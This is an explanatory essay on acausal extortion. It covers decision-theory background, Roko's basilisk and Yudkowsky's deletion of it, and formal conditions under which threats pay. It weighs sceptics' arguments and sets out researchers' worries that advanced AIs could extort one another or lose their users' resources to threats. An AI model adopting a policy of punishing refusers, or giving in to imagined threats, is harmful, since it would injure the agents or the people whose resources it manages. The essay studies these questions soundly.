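# The sceptical case that acausal extortion is a negligible risk

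## What acausal extortion is and when it would pay

Acausal extortion, which many sources call acausal blackmail, is a threat that one agent makes against another without any contact between them. The threatener adopts a policy of harming those who do not do what it wants, and relies on the target to work out by reasoning alone that the policy exists and what it requires. In the purest cases, contact is impossible because the two agents live at different times or in places that no signal connects. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and became widely known through a 2010 thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence.

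Sceptics hold that the risk from such threats is negligible, but some researchers disagree. The dispute covers two separate questions, whether such a threat could work on a human alive today and whether it could work between advanced AIs, or between civilisations able to model one another in detail. Showing that it could not work on humans would not settle whether it could work between AIs. Both questions depend on the same few quantities, most of which are also present in an ordinary threat.

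### An ordinary threat with the talking taken out

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, uses a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

If Bob believes her, paying looks cheaper than refusing. Once he has refused, execution (carrying out the threatened harm) earns Alice nothing and costs her $500, so the threat can profit her only through its effect on Bob before he decides. The essay offers three rules of thumb for when this works well, and the example roughly fits them all. First, the threatener should stand to gain a lot compared with what it may lose, and Alice stands to gain $1,000 against a possible loss of $500. Second, the target should have little to gain by holding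 out compared with what it may lose. Bob saves $1,000 if Alice backs down, but loses $9,000 more than if he had paid if she does not. Third, the harm should fall much more heavily on the target than on the threatener, and here Bob would lose twenty times as much as Alice.

The essay points out that the payoffs alone look like those of haggling over a price. Extortion differs from trade because it leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had never thought of him, whereas trade leaves both parties better off than if each had pursued only its own interests. Acausal extortion differs in the same way from acausal trade, in which agents without contact do each other favours.

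Alice's message tells Bob that the button exists, states the demand, and gives her a chance to show that she is serious. Suppose she sends no message, but Bob knows her so well that he is sure she will press the button on Friday if no money has come. He faces the same choice as before, because his knowledge of Alice replaces her message.

In the next version, Alice doesn't get Bob's answer before she acts. She has to set the button on Thursday, before any money can arrive, so she sets it according to her forecast of what Bob will do. If the forecast is good, little changes, except that an error can now hurt Bob even if he was going to pay.

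Finally, if Alice and Bob are out of each other's reach, Bob can no longer send money, so Alice has to demand something that she cares about and he can do where he is. She also has to threaten something he cares about that is within her reach. She cannot carry out part of the threat as a demonstration, which the essay lists among the usual ways of proving commitment (binding one's later behaviour even when following through is no longer in one's interest). Bob, in turn, cannot retaliate. If he had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and were certain to use it, Alice's cost of execution would rise from $500 to $2,500, and the ratio of harms would drop from 20 to 4.4.

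That leaves only Bob's prediction of Alice's policy and Alice's prediction of Bob's choice. Each must also infer that the other exists. The *acausal trade* entry on LessWrong, the community blog where much of this debate took place, describes how they might do so. People know that there are others with similar goals, problems and minds whom they have never met, and a superintelligence might conclude on general grounds that others like it exist. It would then still have to predict a particular agent, which is harder.

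The parties can also have more or less contact. The post *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes a copy of oneself in the next room, whom one will meet after both have chosen, from a copy in another universe, whom one will never meet. It reserves the word "fully" for cases without any later meeting. The best-known extortion scenario falls between an ordinary threat and that extreme, because the threatener lives in the target's future and can inherit records of what the target did.

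### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The standard example used to explain how a choice could matter to someone it never reaches is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe two agents in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect. The agents reason in exactly the same way, and both know this. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

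An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best physical effects, which here is defecting. Nothing done in one room changes what happens in the other, so the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, though unknown. Let q be the chance that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Both copies reason this way, so both leave with $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry says that causal theorists see cooperation here as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause one.

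An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, so it cooperates. If it learns that it has cooperated, it also learns that its copy has, which is news worth $1,000,000, while learning that it has defected is news worth $1,000.

The logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) also advise cooperation, but for a different reason. Their agent chooses as if it were settling the output of every copy or prediction of its own reasoning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises functional decision theory as an instruction to pick the behaviour you would want from everything that runs the same decision function as you. The agent therefore chooses on the basis that its reasoning will end the same way in both rooms. In updateless decision theory, the agent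 chooses a whole policy, which is a plan for what to do under each possible observation. These theories come up often in discussions of threats because a threat is also a policy.

EDT and the logical theories disagree when a correlation does not come from shared reasoning. In a well-known puzzle, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard form of EDT advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A logical decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision.

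Acausal influence is the dependence of one agent's choice on another's through prediction or shared reasoning, with no signal or physical effect passing between them. It does not require anything to travel backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so anyone who reads one display knows what the other shows.

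It doesn't require a perfect copy either. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are only 80% correlated, so that one agent's cooperation goes with the other's 80% of the time. If defection is matched equally often, then with the dollar figures above, cooperating is worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. In general, if the other agent matches one's choice with probability a, cooperating is better whenever (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means whenever a is above 50.05%. A very slight dependence is therefore enough when the stakes are this lopsided, but there has to be some. A functional decision theorist, like anyone else, defects against an opponent whose decision is unrelated to its own.

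These theories are unfinished. To use one, an agent must work out what would be different if its own reasoning, which is a fixed piece of mathematics, had produced a different result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* remarks that this calls for something like a formal theory of logical causality. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) found no fully satisfactory version of one, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this gap is their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. The answer is obvious without a formal theory when an agent is dealing with an exact copy of itself, but the dispute is about extortion between strangers, and the answer is far from obvious when the agent only half understands the other party.

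### Roko's scenario

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the scenario that made the subject notorious, now known as Roko's basilisk. He imagined humanity building a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered values. Such an AI would want to have come into existence as early and as safely as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them, because the prospect of punishment would have made them give more. The most likely targets were people who had thought the argument through, since they had the best chance of modelling the AI's reasoning. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* shows from Roko's own comments that he meant the argument as a reason never to build an AI of that design, though retellings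 often present it as an appeal for donations. Other users rejected the argument on both readings, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post.

Part of this scenario relies on ordinary causation. What a person does in 2010 can leave traces that a later AI finds, so a target who was sure of the AI's policy would have a causal reason to comply. But the punishment cannot cause anyone in 2010 to donate. It can serve the AI only if the target's decision depended on an accurate idea of what the AI would do. In LessWrong's account of the scenario, knowledge of source code replaces communication. An earlier agent that has read the later agent's program knows how it will treat refusers, and in effect carries a copy of it in its head. The two agents are then in a position much like that of the two prisoners. A later agent that follows CDT would regard the earlier decision as already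 made and would not use any resources to punish it, and the earlier agent would know this from reading the code.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that a pure CDT agent may be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, which makes it a poor threatener. As a target, it gives in to any threat that is credible enough. An agent that follows a logical decision theory could in principle make such threats, but whether it would want to depends on what it stands to lose and on the probabilities involved.

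### When execution pays the threatener

Let G be what the threatener gains if the target complies, and C what it loses by punishing a target that refuses. The threatener can avoid this loss by bluffing, which means letting the target believe in a threat that it will not carry out. Let p₁ be the chance that the target complies if the policy of punishment is real, and p₀ the chance if it is a bluff.

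A real policy brings in G with probability p₁ and costs C with probability 1 − p₁, so it is worth p₁G − (1 − p₁)C. A bluff is worth p₀G, since a bluffer never pays for punishment. Execution therefore pays only if

(p₁ − p₀)G > (1 − p₁)C.

The left side is the value of the extra compliance that a real policy produces, and the right side is the expected cost of punishing those who refuse anyway. For Alice, G is $1,000 and C is $500. If nine Bobs in ten would give in to a real threat, the expected cost is $50, and she should adopt a real policy only if a bluff would work on fewer than 85% of them. If only half would give in, the expected cost is $250, and she should adopt one only if a bluff would work on fewer than 25%.

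The inequality can hold even when hardly anyone complies. Take G = 1,000, C = 1 and p₁ = 1%. A real policy gains 10 on average and loses 0.99 to carrying out punishments, which leaves 9.01. To be worthwhile, it has to raise compliance by about 0.1 percentage points over a bluff. A bluff that would win over 0.95% of targets is worth 9.5, so the threatener does better to bluff, but one that would win over only 0.5% is worth 5, so the real policy is better. A threatener with a great deal to gain and very little to lose by punishing thus needs only a tiny advantage from sincerity, but that advantage can come only from targets who can tell a real policy from a bluff.

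The result also depends on the threatener's decision theory. A CDT threatener that decides after the target has acted treats compliance as fixed, so p₁ equals p₀, the left side is zero, and it should not spend any resources on the threat. For a threatener that follows a logical decision theory, the gap between p₁ and p₀ is as large as the target's insight into its reasoning allows.

C includes the resources used in punishment and the effect of punishment on other agents who observe it. Carrying out the threat may frighten them into complying later, which lowers C, or turn them against the threatener, which raises it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this effect is usually bad for the threatener, but leaves the question open.

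### When compliance pays the target

Let k be the target's loss from complying, and h the harm of the punishment. The threatener correctly judges whether the target has complied, or would comply, with probability a. If it judges that the target has refused, or would refuse, it punishes the target with probability e.

A target that refuses is judged correctly with probability a, so it expects to lose a·e·h. A target that complies pays k, and with probability 1 − a the threatener takes it for a refuser all the same, so its expected loss is k + (1 − a)·e·h. Complying pays only if it is the smaller loss, which works out as

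(2a − 1)·e·h > k.

The factor 2a − 1 is the one that appeared with the imperfect copy. It measures how much difference the target's choice makes to the threatener's verdict. At a = 1 the verdict follows the choice exactly. At a = 0.5 the threatener might as well toss a coin, and then no punishment, however large, gives the target a reason to comply, because compliance does nothing to avert it. What counts is telling the two groups apart. A threatener that takes everybody for a refuser never misses a real one, and has no hold on anyone. (If it recognises refusers and compliers with different accuracies, the factor becomes the sum of the two accuracies minus one.)

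In the ordinary threat, Bob loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 if Alice presses the button. If the button does the same harm whether or not he has paid, he should pay when (2a − 1)·e is above one tenth, where a is the chance that Alice correctly tells whether he paid and e is the chance that she means the threat. If Alice can see whether the money has arrived, a is 1, and Bob should pay even if there is only an 11% chance that she means it. This is why ordinary extortion works on people.

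Without contact, both factors shrink. Suppose the threatener does slightly better than a coin toss, with a = 0.51, and punishes 1% of those it judges to be refusers, so that e = 0.01. Then (2a − 1)·e is 0.0002, and h must exceed 5,000k. If complying takes one evening's work, the punishment has to be as bad as losing nearly fourteen years of evenings. The target must also lower e to account for any doubt about whether the threatener will ever exist, whether it wants what the target supposes, and whether it can inflict the harm at all.

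Compliance can still be justified on paper, because h has no obvious ceiling and anyone can make the target's inequality hold by imagining a worse punishment. But a worse punishment usually takes more resources to inflict, so raising h tends to raise C, which makes the threatener's inequality harder to satisfy.

The two conditions also depend on each other. Targets have a reason to comply only if e is well above zero, which requires that execution benefit the threatener. Execution benefits the threatener only if a real policy of carrying out threats sways enough targets, which requires that complying benefit them. If either condition fails, a clear-sighted agent on the other side will notice, and the threat will no longer work. If both hold, each sustains the other. Logic alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even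 for agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener may foresee that the target would refuse and so never make the threat, or the target may foresee that the threatener has verifiably committed itself and so give in.

The sceptical case consists of five arguments, each of which challenges a different part of the two inequalities. The first, that extortion needs too precise a prediction, concerns a, since 2a − 1 approaches zero as the threatener's judgement approaches a coin toss. The second, that modelling and punishing targets takes resources the threatener could use for its other aims, concerns C. The third, that a threatener has no reason to follow through, concerns p₁ − p₀, the extra compliance that a real policy wins over a bluff. The fourth, that there may be rival threats, concerns the product e·h, because a punishment that another threatener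 attaches to complying offsets the punishment for refusing. The fifth, that targets can refuse, concerns p₁ itself, since a threatener bears C without gaining G when its target gives in to no threat, real or bluffed.

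## Who thinks the risk is negligible, and how far each goes

The LessWrong users who replied to Roko in July 2010 were the first to dismiss the risk. According to LessWrong's account, they objected that an AI which already exists has no real reason to spend resources punishing people for past decisions. Many outsiders still came to believe that the site's users had accepted the argument and lived in fear of it, a mistake that began with the way Yudkowsky handled the post.

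### The deletion of Roko's post

Yudkowsky first left an angry comment in which he called Roko an idiot and wrote, in capitals, that thinking about superintelligences in sufficient detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out blackmail. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the topic. All this took less than four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe beliefs.

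Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong, although his comment, taken alone, suggests that he believed it. He said he "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard and saw no benefit to anyone in leaving the post up. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* adds two other motives. He wanted to spare more people the nightmares that Roko had reported in one reader of such ideas, and he was outraged that Roko had published something that Roko himself believed put its readers in danger.

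Yudkowsky gave this explanation years later, after much ridicule, so on its own it would be weak evidence, but what he wrote in 2010 mostly supports it. In the angry comment, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about blackmailers in "sufficient detail" knew what that detail was, and added that he wasn't sure he knew it himself. In his deletion notice, he wrote that the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He was taking a precaution, but people rarely take precautions against ideas they find absurd, and in 2010 he clearly thought that some argument related to Roko's might work.

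It is harder to establish what the other users thought, because the thread disappeared from the site. RationalWiki's article describes commenters who found the reasoning so compelling that they complained that reading it had put them in more danger. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* maintains that users promptly rejected Roko's basic points, but one commenter there objects that many of them still found something similar plausible. These accounts can all be true if most users rejected the argument as Roko gave it, a few were badly frightened, and an unknown number thought that a better version might exist. RationalWiki also quotes a later comment in which Roko wished he had never come across the ideas and spoke of a probability of around 1 in 500.

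For the roughly five years that the ban lasted, LessWrong's users could not explain on the site why they disagreed with Roko. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, inferring from Yudkowsky's comments that the users "really do believe that". RationalWiki was the main source on the affair for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and David Auerbach wrote in the magazine Slate that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument required. Yudkowsky replied on Reddit's xkcd forum. Users recorded in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* that the forum's moderators removed his comment and then restored it.

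Other outlets repeated the claim, though according to LessWrong's account, none of them had evidence for it beyond the site's own moderation. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, written after Yudkowsky's 2025 book on AI risk, still presents the basilisk as a belief from his website and mentions the ban. Yudkowsky has called removing the original post "a huge mistake".

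The sceptics differ in how much they grant. Some deny that a threatener has any acausal influence to exploit. Yudkowsky and many others on LessWrong accept such influence but deny that it reaches people alive today. The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that advanced agents can influence each other acausally, and expects the results to be benign.

### Rejecting acausal influence outright

People who reject the risk outright usually do so on the basis of causal decision theory (CDT). A threatener in another universe cannot reach the target, and nothing the target does will change what happens there. A threatener in the future can act only after the target has chosen, when punishment can no longer change the choice. Causal decision theorists can accept that two agents' choices are correlated while denying that either agent can use the correlation to affect what the other does.

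The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this position against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose paper he had refereed for a journal. In his version of the copy prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing saves the woman five years if her clone confesses and one year if her clone stays silent. Schwarz therefore thinks she should confess, though he grants that two irrational clones who stayed silent would be out after a year.

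He also offers an explanation of why silence looks attractive. If the woman cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she has a good causal reason to stay silent. When the clone is silent, the two of them serve two years in total if she is silent too, and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. An engineer who wanted cooperative agents could therefore give them some concern for others without changing their decision theory.

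Schwarz also criticises a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their theory, which requires the agent to suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of that kind, so the agent could conclude both that a box would be empty and that it would be full. This is a serious problem for the logical decision theories but not for EDT, because an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of a copy's choice without supposing anything impossible.

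Causal decision theorists accept what their theory implies in the copy prisoner's dilemma, so the case cannot settle the matter. Schwarz says of a similar dispute, over whether to pay a blackmailer, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post that defends cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe, objects that thought experiments are almost never evidence and give no reason to abandon causal decision theory. The objection is fair for a case in which a human meets an exact duplicate, but weaker for software, which anyone with access to the files can copy.

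Extortion depends on how agents actually decide, whichever decision theory is correct. A future AI that punishes refusers because it follows a logical decision theory will do so even if philosophers can show that it is irrational. CDT doesn't protect every target either. Schwarz thinks a person facing ruin would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1, and a causal theorist who was certain of the policy in Roko's scenario would have the same kind of reason to give in. In that scenario, protection would have to come from the AI itself following CDT.

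An AI that starts out with causal decision theory (CDT) might not keep it for long, since an agent can gain by rebuilding itself into one that makes acausal deals. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that disputes the sceptics' case, quotes the LessWrong user Tailcalled, who argues that this incentive covers only deals that begin after the rebuilding. If so, an AI that started out with CDT would never acquire a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed, though it could still acquire a reason to threaten other AIs that came later.

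When the threatener is in a separate universe, CDT protects the target as well, because complying changes nothing there. The exception is a target that might itself be a simulation in the threatener's computer. It has an ordinary causal reason to comply, since the threatener controls what happens to it next. *Is acausal extortion possible*, a LessWrong post by a worried newcomer, depends on this possibility. It describes a hypothetical alien with an obedient superintelligence that runs so many simulations of a person that the person can't be sure of being the original. CDT allows complying in that position, so the sceptic has to argue that hardly anyone is in it.

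RationalWiki's article argues instead that someone who does not regard a simulated copy as himself has no selfish reason to give in to a threat to punish it, because he will not feel the punishment. This deals with threats against copies, provided that he is sure he isn't one and does not care about them for their own sake. It does not address acausal influence in general, because the prisoner who cooperates with her copy does so for her own money and need not think that the copy is her.

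### Heinen's argument from simulation

In *Universes Out of Sync*, Curtis Heinen (2022) argues that acausal trade is impossible under any decision theory. He is responding to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined AIs in separate universes simulating one another, bargaining and joining in a single pact. The pact could then reward or punish simulated copies of those outside it, so if Heinen is right, this form of extortion is impossible too.

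Suppose first that the simulations are perfect. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe, and that real universes cannot communicate with each other. Heinen concludes that an AI cannot observe its own perfect simulation, and so cannot trade. But a simulation can be identical to a real universe and still be accessible to the AI, because it runs on the AI's own hardware and can be inspected like any other program. The universe it resembles remains inaccessible, which is all Alexander's assumption requires.

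Heinen argues that if the simulations are imperfect, small errors will grow until the simulated universe diverges from the real one, and no AI could detect the divergence without seeing the original. A simpler AI would also lag behind a more complex one it was trying to simulate. To prevent this, all the AIs would have to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only through the acausal trade that the limit was supposed to make possible.

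But the prisoners in the copy prisoner's dilemma don't simulate anything. Each thinks the problem through, knowing that the other thinks in the same way. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* bases cooperation between distant civilisations on that kind of similarity. LessWrong's definition of acausal trade likewise requires only that each agent predict what the other wants, and a prediction can be useful without being perfect. When decisions matched only 80% of the time, cooperating was still worth about four times as much as defecting.

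So Heinen has not shown that acausal trade is impossible. But he is right that a simple mind cannot run a complete copy of a more complex one at full speed, so a human could not run such a copy of a superintelligence. His last objection is that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say that everything is mathematics. This counts against Alexander's multiverse of mathematical objects, but not against Roko's scenario, which needs only one universe.

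### Not knowing what is out there

One person who answered *Is acausal extortion possible* made a simpler objection: "You don't even know that other possible worlds actually exist", let alone what is happening in them. The newcomer replied that he accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. On that view, his alien certainly exists somewhere.

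That is less alarming because everything else that is physically possible also exists somewhere. A LessWrong moderator advised the newcomer to weight what happens to his various selves by how much of reality each takes up, so that an event confined to a tiny part of reality would hardly matter. The newcomer had already argued that the alien could make up for this by running a vast number of simulations. Another commenter doubted that it could, because simulating him would require recovering information about him from another branch, which would take more computing power than physics allows.

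The original objector then asked how the newcomer was supposed to know what the alien wanted. The newcomer answered that it could want anything, and that he was worried about having understood the mechanism at all. But this answer undermines most of his case. If the target cannot tell what the threatener demands, it is no more likely to comply with a real policy than with a bluff. Then p₁ equals p₀, and carrying out the threat uses resources and gains nothing.

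None of this shows that acausal influence is unreal. Each of the two prisoners knows that the other exists, what choice she faces and how she reasons. Without that knowledge, their choices would still be correlated, but neither could use the correlation. The objection, which seems right, is that humans lack this knowledge about other worlds. It is weaker against Roko's AI, which, as *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* emphasises, would come from the same planet as its targets and perhaps within decades of their thinking about it. The objector also spoke of "our current level of knowledge", and a civilisation with far better physics might know more.

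People who reject acausal influence outright tend to soften their position when questioned. In the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one user dismisses timeless decision theory, except perhaps for agents that can read each other's code, and says that anyone who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has misunderstood it. When another user raises the case of a clone who is bound to make the same choice, the critic answers that such situations are extremely rare. That may be true for humans, but someone who says so no longer denies acausal influence, only that people often encounter it.

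### Accepting it, but not for present-day humans

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of this narrower view on Reddit in 2014. He starts with the causal argument that a future agent gains nothing by following through, which he calls the most blatant obstacle to Roko's scenario, but he doesn't rely on it. He had proposed a theory on which copies cooperate, and he grants that most challenges to mutual defection also apply to this argument against blackmail.

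His case therefore rests on obstacles that remain even if one accepts acausal influence. He writes that nobody on Earth knows enough to make themselves a target, even if they tried, and that an AI would much prefer to bluff. He mentions further obstacles but keeps them to himself in case his reasoning has a flaw that someone else could exploit. Readers who don't know what these obstacles are can't give them much weight. He also hedges his conclusion, writing that "so far as I know" the basilisk does not work.

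Both of the obstacles he describes concern humans. He allows that two AIs that know each other very well, and are both strongly motivated to cooperate, might succeed in the prisoner's dilemma where a human would fail. He does not infer that AIs could extort one another, and RationalWiki quotes him as saying that, on his theories, rational agents ignore blackmail. But according to LessWrong's account, nobody has formally worked out a blackmail-free equilibrium, so his reassurance to humans is better supported than his expectations about AIs.

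Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, takes the same view of humans. Writing as Raemon (2023) in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he reports that about once a month a new user arrives who is anxious about such threats, and that explanations rarely help for long because each one leaves room for another "what if". He is "pretty confident" that the threats don't work on humans, and mostly refers readers to Yudkowsky's statement for the reasons. He adds that making a specific conditional deal with an AI would require modelling it in great detail, for which he would want something like a planet-sized brain, and that a person vaguely imagining a future AI falls far short of this.

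Arnold also argues that if thinking about acausal threats is dangerous, one should stop, and if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. He adds that people who are stuck in the worry will probably get more from sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist than from another refutation. This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that the threats fail. Arnold also takes most of his argument from Yudkowsky, so the two should not be counted as independent sources.

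The newcomer with the alien agreed that no human can model a superintelligence, but thought that an alien or a human who controlled a superintelligence would be much easier to imagine. One reply was that people know nothing about aliens and are poor at predicting even each other. That seems decisive for aliens but less so for humans, who understand one another well enough for ordinary threats to work every day, though an ordinary threatener normally says what he wants. The newcomer largely accepted the reply and added that the target would have to model what the alien sees as well as what it thinks, because the alien is supposed to be watching.

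*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes the view that such threats fail on humans as an apparent consensus on LessWrong, and rejects it as inconclusive. Its author suspects that a human and an AI need not model each other in detail if both can follow the same short argument to the same conclusion. As evidence that the argument affects people, the author cites the many who remain disturbed by it after hearing the rebuttals. However, an AI gains nothing from their distress unless they also comply, and would not have complied with a bluff.

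### Expecting it to turn out benign

Critch grants more than the other sceptics. He thinks advanced agents may well take account of others they can never contact, and he expects acausal norms to shape most of their dealings. These norms are rules of conduct that such agents could each work out and expect the others to follow. Critch thinks they would look much like familiar morality, with respect for one another's boundaries near the centre and little place for extortion.

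If Critch is right, advanced AIs have little to fear from each other, which Yudkowsky's 2014 statement does not establish. It is less clear whether the same norms would protect humans. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* treats as plausible the idea that the norms would restrain how AIs treat one another, but doubts that they would cover beings too simple to help work them out. Yudkowsky and Arnold think this simplicity keeps humans safe, because a superintelligence has no reason to carry out a threat against a mind that cannot model it.

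## Why some researchers still rank it as important

Researchers who still rank acausal extortion as important can accept that present-day humans are poor targets. They are concerned about advanced AIs and the civilisations that will come to rely on them. One commenter on the post that Arnold wrote as Raemon agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal trade and extortion between humans and AIs probably don't work, but is "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", when the argument about humans "would no longer apply". The worry extends to AIs whether or not they share human values.

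### From human targets to AI targets

Both obstacles that Yudkowsky described in 2014 arise because a human can know so little about a future AI. Advanced AIs might know far more about each other. They could inspect each other's code if they met, and even if they never did, they might have enough computing power to model many possible minds in detail.

The target's condition for complying, (2a − 1)·e·h > k, shows how much difference this could make. In the earlier example, the threatener judged only slightly better than chance and rarely punished, so the punishment had to be 5,000 times as bad as complying. If the threatener judges correctly 95% of the time and punishes half of those it judges to be refusers, the punishment only has to be a little over twice as bad. Nobody knows the real figures for AIs, but they could plausibly be very different from the human ones.

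A threatener also has more to gain from an AI that manages a civilisation's affairs than from one person, because the AI can offer a share of everything the civilisation owns rather than some savings and labour. Suppose that half of all targets would give in to a real threat and that punishing a refuser uses 1 unit of resources. If compliance is worth 10 units, then to break even, a policy of carrying out threats must make five percentage points more targets comply than bluffing would. If compliance is worth 10,000 units, the required difference is only 0.005 percentage points.

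Humans could lose a great deal even if the threat is made only to their AI. If the AI gives in, it gives up their resources. If it refuses and the threatener follows through, the threatener harms something humans care about, since that is what the AI is looking after.

Threats between AIs might still fail, because better prediction also lets a threatener see in advance that its target would refuse.

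### Why the commenter wants AIs to be good at philosophy

The commenter on Arnold's post thinks that fully understanding acausal threats requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter therefore thinks the sensible aim for now is to preserve and improve civilisation's competence at philosophy, so that it decides well when the choices become real. They see advanced AI as the best opportunity to do this, provided that its philosophical ability keeps pace with its other abilities. Such an AI could correct its users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them as a less capable one would.

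An AI that shares its users' values perfectly could still harm them by deferring to whatever they believe about decision theory. If they wrongly conclude that a distant civilisation is threatening them, the AI would hand over their resources for nothing. If they adopt a careless policy of always giving in to threats, that policy may give distant threateners a reason to target them. Making the AI care more about its users would not help, because it already has the right goals.

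This is a good argument for philosophical competence but only weak evidence about extortion, because it would apply to any deep question on which a civilisation could make a serious mistake. The commenter seems aware of this and says only that the problem "contributes" to wanting more competent AIs.

### The case for working on it now

Caspar Oesterheld, whose work on cooperation between distant civilisations was discussed earlier, wants to start sooner. He, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen sought money for a project called *Acausal research and interventions* on Manifund, a site where donors and regrantors fund small projects. Manifund approved it around June 2025. The three planned to test ways of changing how AIs reason about decisions, and to persuade AI companies to adopt the ones that worked.

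Some researchers argue that if humanity builds AIs that share its values, it could lose all its resources by handling acausal interactions badly, or multiply the value it creates by handling them well. They would still care about the outcome if humanity lost control of its AIs, because a cooperative AI could benefit distant civilisations that partly share human values, and an uncooperative one could harm them.

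Some researchers are especially worried about AIs that follow causal decision theory (CDT) or are simply incompetent at decision theory. They argue that such AIs would be vulnerable to acausal "money pumps", which are series of deals that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it poorer. An AI with the right values might lose so much this way that it would be "effectively unaligned". It would also miss chances to cooperate with agents it can contact and agents it can't.

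The proposal gives no worked example of a money pump that involves a threat. One could arise if the target might be a simulation, a possibility that can give even a CDT agent a reason to comply. A threatener who could easily make a target suspect this might extract a lot. But much of what the three researchers fear losing is the benefit of cooperation, which can be lost without any threatener.

### How an early leaning could lock itself in

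Even a civilisation with plenty of time may not be able to leave all this to wiser successors. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen argue that the successors' views may depend on what early AIs happen to believe. An agent that reasons causally and designs its own successor will want the successor to reason causally too. The successor may cooperate with agents that the redesign can physically affect, but will have no reason to take account of others. Becoming more intelligent will not necessarily change this, because the successor is not making a mistake by its own standards.

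People could also pass this leaning on to later models. Most know little about decision theory, and a language model is much easier to consult than an expert. If early models favour CDT and persuade their users, those users may build the next models to favour it. The three researchers apply the same reasoning to other decision theories, and say they want a future in which people and AIs reflect carefully before any naive view becomes locked in.

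They also list reasons to expect AIs to lean towards CDT. It is one of the leading theories among philosophers, and ordinary game theory assumes it. AI companies might instil it unintentionally, or choose it because it makes AIs easier to control. They also write that most multi-agent reinforcement learning produces CDT-like behaviour.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) tested whether such training also changes what a model believes. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy could in effect give up one point to give the other copy two points, so mutual cooperation earned one point each and mutual defection earned nothing. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's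 average.

This method favours defection even though defection makes the whole group worse off. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperator scores about 0.8 and a defector about 1.8, against a group average of 0.9. Training therefore strengthens the defector's reasoning, and continues to do so as the average score falls towards zero.

After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On a separate set of 130 questions about its attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Most of the 24 were about concrete situations, such as games with several players or with a predictor. Only three were about abstract questions, as were both answers that moved the other way. The evidence that Kimi's general philosophy changed therefore comes mainly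 from the direct question.

The experiment confirms one step in the lock-in argument, that training a model's behaviour can change its stated decision theory. But the researchers say companies are very unlikely to train their products in games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They add that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary multi-agent training, and that later training might easily reverse the effect.

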